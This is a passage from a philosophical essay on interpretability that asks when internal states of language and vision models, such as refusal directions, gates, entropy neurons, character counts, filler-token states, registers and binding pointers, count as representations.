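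Zhao and colleagues causally separated the judgement of harm from the refusal signal by asking the models whether a request could cause harm. Models usually refuse harmful requests, but here "no" meant that the request was harmless. For harmless requests, strengthening the judgement of harm changed the answer from "no" to "certainly", while strengthening the refusal signal generally left it at "no". In an ordinary conversation, strengthening either one leads to a refusal, so that test alone would have suggested the same label for both.

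Later work supports the distinction but limits how far it generalises. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that a multilingual model detects harm and produces the refusal along nearly perpendicular directions in different layers. *HARC* (2026) reports that the corresponding directions in the models it examined are closely coupled in the middle layers and separate most clearly in the late ones. What triggers a refusal also varies between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that refusal in one model depended on a narrow signal of harm and not on the broader content behind the model's moral judgements, but that refusal in another model did draw on that broader content. A label that fits the refusal signal in one model may therefore not fit it in another.

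### "Pass this now"

If the refusal signal doesn't represent that a request is harmful, it may represent what to do about the request. Philosophers call this directive content. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan 1995) explains it with a grocery list. If a shopper comes back without the milk on the list, the shopper has made the mistake, because the list directed what to buy. If the same list is an inventory of what is in the bag, the list is wrong. A directive representation can't be false, but the system can fail to carry it out. Millikan proposed that some representations are both descriptive and directive, and Shea also allows for both kinds of content.

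Someone who thinks gates represent something could therefore propose that an open feed-forward unit means "pass this now" and a forget gate near 1 means "keep this number". Both gates have consumers, and training shaped them because passing or keeping the signal at the right moment improved the predictions. On Millikan's view, as *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* summarises it, a directive sign guides its consumer, whose function is to make the world match the sign. The forget gate could also have both descriptive content ("the verb is still to come") and directive content ("keep this number"). Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if simple representations have both, theories like Millikan's imply that all representations do. If so, directive content wouldn't distinguish a gate from any other representation.

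The obvious objection is that the proposal makes every switch a representation. A light switch would mean "let the current through", and a door stop would mean "stop moving here", an absurd result that Ramsey mentions. Ward would count such states as triggers, like the heart's contractions, rather than representations.

An LSTM's forget gate has a further problem. Its instruction would be to keep the old memory, and the network carries this out by multiplying the old memory by f. If f is 1, the multiplication preserves the old value in full. The consumer cannot fail to carry out the instruction, so we can't separate the instruction from its execution. The network can fail at a later task, such as choosing a verb that agrees with the subject, but then we need a reason to include that outcome in the gate's content.

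Ward proposes a test that would exclude triggers. A directive state is a representation only if it makes a specific contribution to some outcome and can produce that outcome through different behaviours. For instance, a state of the premotor cortex can represent grasping because it leads to different finger movements depending on the object and the starting position of the hand. The brain activity that keeps someone balanced helps them throw a ball, but its contribution isn't specific because it is just as useful for many other actions. Ward also excludes the arms of the Watt governor, since they can move the engine's valve only through a fixed linkage.

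By this standard, feed-forward units and forget gates are triggers, because each affects its signal through one fixed operation. They could still have descriptive content, which Ward's test doesn't address. The refusal signal is a better candidate for a directive representation, since a model can decline a request in many different wordings. The reversed question is evidence against this, because strengthening the signal still tended to produce "no" even though that answer didn't decline anything. This suggests that the signal may be tied to words that usually occur in refusals rather than to the outcome of declining.

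The test depends on what counts as a different behaviour. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and a gate can let through 80 or 90 percent of a signal. If these are different behaviours, almost every trigger passes the test. Ward suggests that the answer may depend on what researchers are trying to explain, or on which behaviours the consumer itself distinguishes, and acknowledges problems with both replies. Some philosophers who study signalling seem to hold the opposite view, since they assign a signal more directive content the more rigidly its receiver responds to it. Ward replies that they assume the state is a signal and ask only what kind of content it has. The dispute matters for gates in particular because a gate's effect on the next step is about as rigid as an effect can be.

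### Evidence for a particular gate

A researcher can test whether a gate has descriptive content by separating the proposed condition from whatever normally accompanies it. For unit 1150, they could use sentences that mislead the reader, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", where most people at first take "raced" for the main verb. If the unit represents whether the main verb is still to come, its activation should sometimes drop after "raced", as if the main verb had already appeared. The number units should then become ready to store a new number, and in versions of the sentence where the two nouns differ in number, the network should be more likely to choose a verb that agrees with "barn".

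The researcher could also turn unit 1150 negative at "car" in "The boys near the car". If Lakretz and colleagues are right about the circuit, the network should then store the number of "car" and choose "greets". That result would confirm that the unit controls the number units, but a mere switch would produce it too. The researcher could then hold the unit at a positive value after the main verb and look for effects unrelated to number. A sentence rarely ends before its main verb, so a network that uses the unit to record that the verb is still to come might become less likely to predict a full stop. If the edit changed nothing except the two memories, we could explain all the unit's effects by describing it as a switch that the sentence's structure sets.

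A test for directive content would instead prevent the model from producing the outcome in its usual way. For the refusal signal, a researcher could have the model answer only with one of two neutral symbols, one for accepting a request and one for declining it, and swap their meanings halfway through. If the signal represents declining, strengthening it should favour whichever symbol currently means "decline". If strengthening it has no consistent effect on the choice, or favours the same symbol after the swap, the signal probably just triggers a particular kind of output.

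## Does a normalisation signal represent confidence, or only set a scale?

A language model normalises its residual stream one last time before it predicts a token, and the divisor in this step affects how certain the prediction is. Some neurons influence the output mainly by changing that divisor, and researchers say they regulate the model's confidence. These neurons may represent how reliable the prediction is, or they may only make it more or less certain without representing anything.

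### How a scale changes certainty

After the last block, the model multiplies the normalised vector by an output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose there are only three possible words, with logits of 2, 1 and 0:

| Logits | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
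| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Halving the logits leaves the ranking unchanged but makes the prediction less certain. Its entropy rises from 1.20 to 1.47 bits, compared with 1.58 bits if all three words were equally likely.

Being less certain helps only if the model is wrong. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next word. If that is the first word, halving the logits raises the loss from 0.41 to 0.68. If it is the third word, the loss falls from 2.41 to 1.68. A smaller scale therefore raises the loss a little when the model is right and lowers it more when the model is badly wrong.

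A neuron can halve the logits through normalisation alone. Suppose the final vector is (2, 1, 0, 2), and the output matrix multiplies the first three normalised entries by 1.5 and ignores the fourth. The vector's length is 3, so RMSNorm multiplies every entry by 2/3, and the logits are 2, 1 and 0. If a neuron raises the fourth entry to 5.57, the length doubles to 6 and the logits halve to 1, 0.5 and 0.

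### Entropy neurons

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, showed that some real neurons work much like this. Earlier researchers had noticed neurons in GPT-2's last feed-forward block that had large output weights but hardly seemed to affect the logits. This was puzzling because weight decay tends to shrink weights that don't improve predictions. One group named them entropy neurons after finding that raising their activations changed the output's entropy more than raising other neurons' activations did.

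GPT-2 Small's output matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues calculated how strongly it amplifies different directions of the residual stream, and found about a dozen that have almost no effect on the logits. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively in these directions, so they lengthen the residual stream vector without directly favouring any token.

To test whether the neurons act through normalisation, Stolfo and colleagues set each one to its average in two ways. They either recalculated the divisor afterwards or froze it at its original value:

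total effect = average change in loss with the divisor free

direct effect = average change in loss with the divisor frozen

share through normalisation = 1 − direct effect / total effect

They ignored the sign of each change so that gains and losses would not cancel. In the example with four numbers, freezing the divisor at 3 keeps the logits at 2, 1 and 0 whatever the fourth entry is, so the direct effect is zero and the share is 100 percent.

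On 25,600 tokens of web text in GPT-2 Small, the two effects were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons but differed substantially for six entropy neurons from the same layer. The share of the entropy neurons' effect that went through normalisation was around 80 percent in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 percent in Pythia and Gemma models, where the neurons seem to work largely by other means.

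Many interpretability methods treat the divisor as a constant, so they would largely miss an entropy neuron. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found that one such method's estimates of the direct effects of GPT-2 Small's attention heads were off by 49 percent of the average effect.

### What makes the neurons active

The frozen-divisor test shows how a neuron affects the output, but not what the neuron responds to. Stolfo and colleagues kept the activation of neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small's last block from rising above its average. The loss fell slightly where the model had predicted the right token and rose where it had been confidently wrong, so the neuron normally acts as a hedge. In one text, for instance, the model confidently predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the loss from this mistake.

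Stolfo and colleagues gave the model texts of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy. During the copy, the model was far more certain and made better predictions, yet the neuron became more active. Capping the neuron's activity at its average from the first 100 tokens reduced the output's entropy by up to 70 percent. In ordinary texts that repeated six tokens, the reduction was up to 20 percent. High activity therefore can't just mean that the prediction is uncertain. At most, it could mean that the prediction would otherwise be too certain.

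The neuron's activity depends partly on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Making the most important induction head attend only to the first token lowered the neuron's average activation during the copy from about 9 to about 4. Replacing the head's output with its average during repetition lowered the activation only to about 8. That average contains no details about any particular token, so the neuron seems to respond to a general signal that the text is repeating. Inserting the same average before the repetition began had little effect, so the signal isn't enough by itself.

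In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) studied conflicts between what a prompt states and what a model has learned. They found a different role for entropy neurons, which suppressed copying from the prompt in a range of models. A neuron that reduces copying will also reduce certainty whenever copying would have made the model certain. The experiments with repeated text therefore fit a label such as "there is something here to copy" as well as they fit one about confidence.

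Entropy neurons also don't account for all differences in confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions that had received further training. It found largely the same entropy neurons in both, with similar output weights, and concluded that these neurons could not explain the difference in confidence. However, it compared weights rather than activity, so the same neurons might still receive different inputs. Stolfo and colleagues also found other neurons that lower a model's confidence without relying on the divisor, by moving its prediction towards each token's overall frequency.

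### Models without normalisation

If normalisation is needed to represent confidence, removing it should affect confidence specifically. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and then divides by their standard deviation, σ. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) replaced σ with a fixed number that didn't depend on the text. Replacing every σ at once irreparably damaged GPT-2 Small, so Heimersheim replaced them one at a time and trained the model briefly after each step, using about 500 million tokens in total. The first token initially needed its own fixed number because its σ is much larger.

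The final model had a loss of 3.000 on web text, compared with 2.966 for a model that received similar training but kept LayerNorm. On a more varied collection called The Pile, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Baroni and colleagues repeated this with all four sizes of GPT-2, adding a penalty during training to keep σ similar across positions. These are the losses on web text:

| Model | With LayerNorm | Without LayerNorm |
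|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 |

The original models can't work without a varying divisor, but after brief retraining they predict text almost as well without one. Longer training didn't close the remaining gap.

The models without LayerNorm were overconfident, though. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the output fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, but gives a confidence interval from 0.018 to 0.020.)

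Baroni and colleagues also fixed the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium at their average activations. This increased the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. The result confirms how the neurons work, but it doesn't help us decide what they represent, because it follows almost directly from the design. With a fixed divisor, nothing written in directions that the output matrix maps to zero can affect the output. Baroni and colleagues suspect that losing these neurons explains only part of the overconfidence.

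The comparison does show how much a representation depends on its consumer. An entropy neuron in the retrained model could respond to texts exactly as before and carry the same information. But the network would no longer use that information, so the neuron would fail Harding's second criterion, even if it had met that criterion in the original model.

### Keeping the logits within a range

Part of what the final normalisation does is unrelated to the reliability of particular predictions. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) proposes that it anchors the scale of the output during training. Normalisation cancels any change in the length of the vector it receives, so training can't reduce the loss just by lengthening that vector. Without normalisation, enlarging all the logits in proportion reduces the loss on every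 token the model already predicts correctly, so the logits keep growing.

Kanavalau and colleagues replaced the final normalisation with a penalty during training:

penalty = λ · (size of the vector − target size)²

λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the target is the same for every token. In models with 1 to 30 million parameters, trained on simple stories, this stopped most of the growth. Removing all normalisation then increased the loss by only 0.8 to 1.8 percent.

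Anchoring to a fixed target may also prevent rare, extreme losses. On The Pile, the version of GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm by Baroni and colleagues had an average loss of 130, though its median loss was close to the original model's. The average was so high because three of the 10,000 texts had losses of up to 5 million on single tokens. The version by Kanavalau and colleagues had an average loss of 2.65. The two teams' methods differ in several ways, so the fixed target may not fully explain the difference. But a target that never changes carries no information about whether a given prediction is reliable, so if it can keep the logits within a reasonable range, doing so doesn't require a representation of confidence.

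### Divisive normalisation in the brain

Neuroscientists have proposed a similar operation as a basic computation of the brain. In divisive normalisation, as *Perceptual resolution of ambiguity* describes it, a neuron's activity is its input divided by the pooled activity of neighbouring neurons plus a constant:

response = input / (pooled activity + constant)

Suppose two neurons have inputs of 20 and 10, the pool is the sum of these inputs, and the constant is 10. The responses are 0.50 and 0.25. If both inputs become ten times stronger, the responses rise only to 0.65 and 0.32, and the first neuron still responds twice as strongly as the second.

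Researchers first proposed the normalization model to explain responses in the visual cortex of cats, and *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex* cites later evidence from monkeys and humans. In *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex*, a model with a learned divisor predicted macaque neurons' responses to natural images better than some simpler models did. The usual explanations of the divisor's purpose don't mention confidence. *Normalization governs attentional modulation within human visual cortex*, for example, lists keeping responses within a workable range and reducing redundant information.

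*Sensory noise predicts divisive reshaping of receptive fields* connects the divisor with uncertainty. It shows that a circuit can make the best possible estimate of a stimulus from noisy signals if local inhibitory neurons divide the activity of other neurons. These inhibitory neurons resemble entropy neurons, since both reduce other signals by division. But this result doesn't establish that the inhibitory neurons represent the noise, because they might produce the right amount of inhibition just by responding to how active their neighbours are.

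### The dispute over the label

The case for calling an entropy neuron a representation begins with two of the criteria described earlier. The neuron's activity seems to carry information about when the model is likely to be overconfident, and the final step uses this activity to hedge. Training may also have recruited the neuron for that reason, as Dretske's theory requires. Lengthening the final vector by a small fraction t changes the loss by approximately

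t · (logit of the actual word − average logit)

where the average weights each logit by its probability. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the average is 1.58. The loss therefore rises by 0.42t if the first word comes next, and falls by 0.58t or 1.58t if the second or third does. Training will favour a neuron that lengthens the vector if its activity coincides with the second kind of case often enough to outweigh the first. If so, the neuron's connection with overconfidence helps to explain why it has such large weights.

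Someone who thinks the neuron only sets a scale can point out that the final normalisation responds only to length, so any other vector of the same length in the ignored directions would have nearly the same effect. The temperature setting in many chat programs, which divides the logits before the program picks a token, would also have nearly the same effect. Setting it to 2 halves the logits and makes the model less certain, but the setting doesn't represent anything about the model's reliability.

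An entropy neuron's activation changes with the text, whereas a temperature setting stays the same unless someone changes it. If the user adjusted the temperature after checking how often the model had been wrong, the setting would carry information about the model's reliability. We therefore can't tell whether the neuron represents confidence from its effect on the output alone, and we have to find out what makes its activation change.

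The question is harder because "confidence" can mean several things. Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no precise definition and use rough substitutes, mainly the entropy of the output. But if the neuron represented the output's uncertainty, it could hardly misrepresent it, because it helps to produce that uncertainty. The forget gate raises the same difficulty, since it carries out its own supposed instruction.

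A better candidate for the target is how often the model's predictions are right in similar contexts. This frequency is distinct from the neuron's activity, and the neuron could misrepresent it. One surprising token would not prove a mistake, just as a dry day doesn't refute a forecast of a 70 percent chance of rain. The neuron would be wrong if it indicated that a class of predictions was unreliable when those predictions were nearly always right.

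### How the signal could be wrong

To separate reliability from repetition, a researcher could give the model two kinds of repeated text, one with exact copies and one in which one token in five is changed at random, so that copying is less reliable than it looks. The researcher would compare the neuron's activity at positions where the logits would be equally spread out without its contribution. If the neuron represents the risk of overconfidence, it should be more active in the texts with random changes. If it only detects repetition, it should be about equally active in both, or less active where the changes have interrupted the repetition.

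To test whether the neuron can misrepresent reliability, the researcher could use a misleading text that begins with several altered copies and continues with exact ones. If the neuron represents reliability, it should stay active for a while after the alterations stop, wrongly indicating that copying is still risky, and the model's predictions should be less confident than is warranted. Lowering the neuron to its usual value for equally reliable texts should then improve the model's calibration.

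That improvement alone would be weak evidence, because lowering any state that reduces the logits makes correct predictions more certain. The researcher would also need to show that the unnecessary hedging lasts longer when the misleading evidence was stronger, for instance after ten altered copies instead of two. A control text with the same number of exact copies would show whether the number of repetitions explains the effect.

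The test could work better on a state in an earlier layer. The output of a neuron in the last block goes straight to the final normalisation, so no other part of the network can use it, but an earlier state might affect several kinds of behaviour. If raising it made the model spread its predictions more widely and also write "probably" more often or look for more evidence before answering, the label "confidence" would explain a range of behaviour, as Yetman's account requires. If raising it only shrank the logits, "setting a scale" would describe everything it does.

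## When does a running total or a scratch state stand for something?

A container can hold a sum without representing it. A shopping bag holds everything the shopper has put in it, while the checkout display shows the total price. The shopper needs the bag to carry the goods home, but only the display can be wrong about what they cost. Transformers have counterparts of the bag, the display, and the scrap paper someone might use to work out the bill by hand.

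### The sum that every transformer needs

After n blocks, the residual stream is the sum of the token's embedding, h₀, and the output F of each block:

hₙ = h₀ + F₁(norm(h₀)) + F₂(norm(h₁)) + … + Fₙ(norm(hₙ₋₁))

The model needs this sum because later blocks receive the outputs of earlier ones only through the stream. Setting the whole stream to zero halfway through would make the model fail at every task, but that failure wouldn't show that the stream represents the total of anything.

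Suppose the stream has two entries, both starting at 0. One block adds 2 to the first entry, another adds 5 to the second, and a third adds 3 to the first, which gives (5, 5). A later block that reads the second entry gets what one earlier block wrote, so the stream has only delivered a message. A block that reads the first entry gets the sum of 2 and 3 and can't recover the two numbers. If they are the lengths of two words and the later block uses their sum to work out how much room is left on a line, the entry may represent a length. If the numbers are unrelated, the first entry is just two messages that have interfered with each other.

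### A count of characters

Many emails, court rulings and pieces of computer code have a maximum line width. To predict where a line ends, a language model has to know how many characters the line already contains, although it receives only a sequence of tokens with no lengths attached. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, investigated how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. (Anthropic first published the study in October 2025.)

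One of their texts has a limit of 50 characters per line, and its last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. A space and "aluminum" would bring the line to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number were 50 instead, the next word would be "tin", which would fit because it would bring the line to only 46.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after an early layer for every count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95 percent of the variation between these averages, which formed a twisting curve. Along the curve, the count changes the vector's direction. To keep 150 counts apart along a single direction, the model would need vectors of very different lengths, and normalisation would mostly even out those differences.

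The curve is the sum of contributions from several attention heads. Each head attends to the preceding line break for the first few tokens of a line, then gradually spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output roughly reflects the number of tokens in the line times an average token length of about four characters, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. Different heads make this switch at different distances. Each head in the first layer can move the stream only along a nearly straight line, but together they produce the curve. Five of them account for 93 percent of the variation in the count, and 11 heads in the first two layers account for 97 percent. The model works out a new estimate at every token rather than adding each word to an earlier total.

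Other heads use the count. The model stores the width of earlier lines at the line-break tokens, on a second curve. A "boundary head" forms its query from the count and its key from the width, and its weights rotate the two curves so that they match when the count is slightly below the width. The cosine similarity between the directions for counts and widths is at most about 0.25 in the residual stream, but reaches almost 1 for the matching pairs inside the boundary head. One boundary head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several with different offsets can. Later layers combine the remaining space with the length of the likely next word.

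When Gurnee and colleagues removed the count's subspace at one early layer, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also changed the count directly at the end of the line about aluminum by subtracting the average state for the original count and adding the average for another one. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model started a new line. The model should break the line if the inserted count leaves too little room and continue it otherwise.

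There is therefore good evidence that the count meets all three widely accepted criteria. It carries information about the text, the boundary heads use that information, and the match between the state and the number of characters explains why the model breaks lines correctly with different words and widths. If the subspace only transported signals, we would have no reason to expect an inserted count to have the same effect as a line of that length.

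The count can apparently also be wrong. Some of the counting heads attend to the symbol "@@" in records of changes to computer code, where it marks a place where a new line count may start. When Gurnee and colleagues put "@@" into the text about aluminum without changing the line lengths, these heads attended to it as well as to the line break, and the model became less likely to start a new line. Most of the 180 two-character sequences they tried had only a moderate effect, and those that substantially disrupted the prediction were mostly common in code. Harding's correction test would go further. Researchers would read the model's wrong count from the curve after "@@", then check whether restoring the right count makes the line break likely again.

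A neat curve alone is not evidence that a model uses it. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares a model trained directly on line breaking with one trained to arrange its counts along a helix. The second followed the helix more closely (R² of 0.93 against 0.73), but its line breaks were off by 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 for the first. A count is also hard to recognise from the texts that activate it. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, which extends the study to openly available models, reports that automatically generated labels often miss features' role in counting.

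### A total that a decision can do without

Neuroscientists have found a state that looks like a running total but seems unnecessary for the decision it tracks. A monkey judging the overall direction of moving dots can do better by accumulating evidence over time. *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, a 2016 study by Katz and colleagues, examined neurons in brain area LIP during this task. The neurons' firing closely resembled the accumulation of evidence, and its fluctuations correlated strongly with the monkeys' choices.

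But when Katz and colleagues temporarily inactivated LIP, the monkeys judged the motion as well as before. The result held across many trials and sessions, and with other stimuli and target arrangements. The inactivation was strong enough to change behaviour, since it affected which targets the monkeys selected in a control task where they could choose freely. Katz and colleagues conclude that strong correlations with a decision may come from secondary signals that don't help to compute it.

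But a state can be in use even if its loss does no lasting harm, like either of the two rocks in Mueller's example. A later study, *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, reports that inactivating this part of the brain does impair decisions in four monkeys, and that the animals compensate at two time scales. Katz and colleagues had argued that the stability of their result is evidence against several forms of compensation, so the two studies disagree about how to interpret intact performance. Compensation is less of a problem in a language model because its weights don't change during an experiment, so it can't relearn the task, although a backup component can still take over at once.

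To find out whether activity in LIP represents accumulated evidence, researchers also need to know which parts of the brain use it. One candidate is the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that helps control eye movements. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, researchers inactivated part of it while monkeys performed a similar task. A model fitted to the monkeys' behaviour indicated that their threshold for choosing the target in the affected part of the visual field rose by 31.9 percent. This fits the idea that the colliculus detects when a total is large enough, but it doesn't establish that the total has to come from LIP. If another area can also supply it, losing LIP might make little difference.

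### Dots as scrap paper

Someone who multiplies two large numbers may need a sheet of paper. The digits they write on it represent numbers, but the paper itself doesn't. A scratch state similarly includes both a slot where the network can store an intermediate result and the result stored there.

Inserting meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, between a question and its answer gives a language model extra positions to compute in. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tested whether a small transformer could use them. The model had to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero when each column is added separately and only the last digit of its sum counts. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 are both 10. With lists of 12 three-digit numbers, models with dots were always right, while models without them were right 66 percent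 of the time, close to guessing, even after five times as many training steps.

The model can divide the work among the dots. Each dot's hidden state can store the sum of one pair of numbers, and the next layer can check whether the list contains a third number that completes it. To test whether the dots' states held useful work, Pfau and colleagues froze a trained model except for its last attention layer, then retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots. The model reached 98 percent accuracy with 60 percent of the dots. A model trained on problems easy enough to solve without dots needed only 2 percent of them for perfect accuracy, so the first result wasn't just due to the retrained layer solving the problem itself.

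A model gets little benefit from a slot unless it has learned to write in it. Models trained only on examples with dots stayed at about 71 percent accuracy on slightly longer lists, no better than without dots. To benefit from the dots, they also needed training examples with the pairwise sums written out. Training on written steps generally didn't help models use dots when those steps depended on the results of earlier ones. Pfau and colleagues also cite tests from 2023 in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler tokens.

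Some newer models benefit from filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) found that filler raised accuracy on small systems of equations from 31 to 61 percent for DeepSeek V3 and from 18 to 36 percent for Kimi K2, both large open models. When DeepSeek had to recall one fact and add a number to it, dots, a counting sequence and the alphabet helped about equally, while scrambled sequences helped less. The choice of filler therefore hardly matters, as long as it isn't disruptive.

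The states at those symbols do depend on the question. Brauer and colleagues asked for sums such as the atomic number of tungsten (74) plus that of carbon (6), and read the hidden states by applying the model's output matrix to them, a method called the logit lens. The first number tended to appear at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared just before the answer when the model answered correctly. When it answered wrongly, the two numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

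To test whether the model used these states, Brauer and colleagues copied the keys and values at the dots from one question into another that added the same number to a different fact. With 100 dots, the answer to the source question rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible outputs, and the model gave that answer in 13 percent of cases. In the systems of equations, the copy changed 35 percent of the answers but produced the source's answer only 6 percent of the time, so most of the changes disrupted the original answer without transferring the source's. The model can still attend to the original question, which may be why it rarely gives the source's answer.

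A more precise swap gives better evidence of what particular dots contain. In questions with two facts, Brauer and colleagues copied the states only at the 12 positions where they could most often read the first number. This moved the source's answer up by 65 places, compared with 70 for copying every dot and 12 for copying the other 41 positions. The model seems to use the states at particular dots as records of particular numbers, at least in these tasks, which Brauer and colleagues chose because the intermediate values have names.

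Deleting the dots would remove both the slots and the states in them, so it can't show whether the network depends on the slots themselves or on what they hold. Copying in other states changes only what the slots hold. The state that holds 74 is a good candidate for representing tungsten's atomic number. Its slot is necessary for the extra accuracy but represents nothing, and may hold something else on the next question.

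### Registers in image models

The distinction is harder to apply to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process each patch as a token. In some of these models, a few patches in plain areas, such as a uniform background, acquire very large vectors and attract much of the attention. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) reports that these outliers disappear from the image patches if the model is trained with extra, initially empty tokens called registers. Its explanation, as later researchers summarise it, is that the model had been reusing unimportant patches to store information about the whole image. The rival explanation is that registers mainly provide constants, like the massive activations discussed earlier.

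In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found that fewer than ten neurons in one layer of the image model OpenCLIP seemed to drive the outliers. When they set such neurons to zero, the model's accuracy at classifying photographs fell by about 20 percent. When they moved the neurons' activity to an untrained register, an added token that started as a vector of zeros, accuracy stayed at 71.3 percent. The model therefore needs the large values, but they don't have to be in the image's own tokens.

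Writing the large values into a patch also erases what was there. Some attacks fool these models by putting the name of the wrong object in an image. Moving the large values onto the patches with the misleading word reduced the success rate of these attacks from 50.5 to 7.5 percent.

Jiang and colleagues then trained probes to identify the object in a photograph from the state of a single token in another model, DINOv2:

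| Token | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| The token that normally summarises the image | 85.6% |
| A patch in the centre of the image | 73.3% |
| An outlier patch | 84.5% |
| A trained register | 83.1% |
| An untrained register | 84.5% |

Registers therefore carry a lot of information about the image. But attention spreads such information widely, as the central patch shows, so finding it in a register doesn't prove that the register's function is to gather it.

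Other measurements by Jiang and colleagues favour the explanation in terms of constants. When they divided the large values among five untrained registers instead of using just one, the total contribution to other tokens hardly changed (cosine similarity 0.985). A single artificial register also approximated the contribution of four trained ones, though less closely (0.834). They suggest that trained registers may mainly serve to hold large activations. However, these comparisons vary the number of registers, not the image, so one register might suffice and still contribute something different for a cat than for a bus.

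A researcher could test this by giving the model a photograph of a cat and replacing the register's state with its state from a photograph of a bus. If later layers use the register as a record of the image, the model's output should shift towards "bus". If they use it as a constant, the output should hardly change, even when the replacement is the register's average state over many photographs.

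The answer may also differ between registers in the same model. In *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues (2026) added registers to models that generate images. Probes identified the type of image with an accuracy of about 90 percent from some registers, 40 percent from others, and 2 percent from those with the largest vectors. They conclude that some registers carry information about the whole image while others only absorb magnitude.

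Even engineers who design a token can be mistaken about what a network uses it for. Some image generators receive several copies of a class token, which specifies what to draw, such as a particular kind of bird. Starodubcev and colleagues found that these tokens behave much like registers. On FID, a measure of image quality for which lower is better, the smallest model scored 7.39 without extra tokens, 5.30 with empty registers and 4.71 with the class tokens. Empty registers therefore provided about three quarters of the improvement without giving the model any more information about the class.

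### Pointers and binding labels

A state can also help a network find information stored elsewhere. If a text mentions a green square and a blue circle, a model has to track which colour belongs to which shape. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found that sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA models attach similar labels to things that belong together, so "green" and "square" would share one label, and "blue" and "circle" another (*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*). The labels are vectors in a continuous space, and the closer two of them are, the harder it is for the model to distinguish them.

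Prakash and colleagues describe a related mechanism in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025). Suppose a story says that Bob fills a jar with tea and Carla fills a cup with milk, and then asks what is in the cup. In simplified form, the model finds the answer as follows:

1. It gives "cup" a label meaning roughly "the second object", whatever the object is.
2. It stores one copy of the label, the address, together with the information about milk.
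3. It stores another copy, the pointer, at the token where it needs the answer.
4. An attention head matches the pointer with the address and retrieves "milk".

The pointer is like a cloakroom ticket. The number 17 identifies a hook but doesn't describe the coat on it, and a guest who gets the wrong ticket receives someone else's coat. Similarly, a pointer to the second object should retrieve "milk" in this story and "sand" in a story where the second object contains sand. If inserting the same pointer produced "milk" in both stories, it would be a trigger for that word and not a pointer.

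The labels that Prakash and colleagues found record the order in which the story mentions things, so they may refer to something in the text as well as in the network's memory. One could object that a pointer is more like a key, which the lock's owner may depend on but which doesn't represent the lock. The attention head also responds only to a match between two vectors, and perhaps any matching pair would do. Because the labels record order, though, they are less arbitrary than this comparison suggests.

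### Is an internal target enough?

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini (2008) argues in *Computation without Representation* that we can identify computational states by their functions in a mechanism, without mentioning any content. He opposes the view that all computation requires representation because what a state represents is part of what makes it the computational state it is. If he is right, we could describe the lookback completely as copying a vector, matching it and retrieving whatever is stored with it. The lookback is a computation, and the model can't answer without it, but that would not imply that the pointer represents anything.

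His opponents may require very little of a representation. Dewhurst, who also rejects their view, quotes a version that requires only "a basic notion of aboutness or reference" linking a state to a content. A pointer could easily meet that requirement. *Explaining computation without semantics* (Fresco, 2010) takes a middle position, arguing that only "implicit intrinsic representations" might have a justified role in identifying computations. A state that refers to another part of the same system is perhaps the most natural example.

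Piccinini's argument doesn't exclude internal representations, because a computational state can have content even if we can identify the state without mentioning that content. The criteria that most philosophers accept require a target other than the state itself, but the target can be inside the network. A pointer can meet these criteria if it carries information about where the model stored something, a head uses that information, and the match between the pointer and the location explains why the head retrieves the right item. Marstaller and colleagues' measure would not count this information, because it includes only information about the environment.

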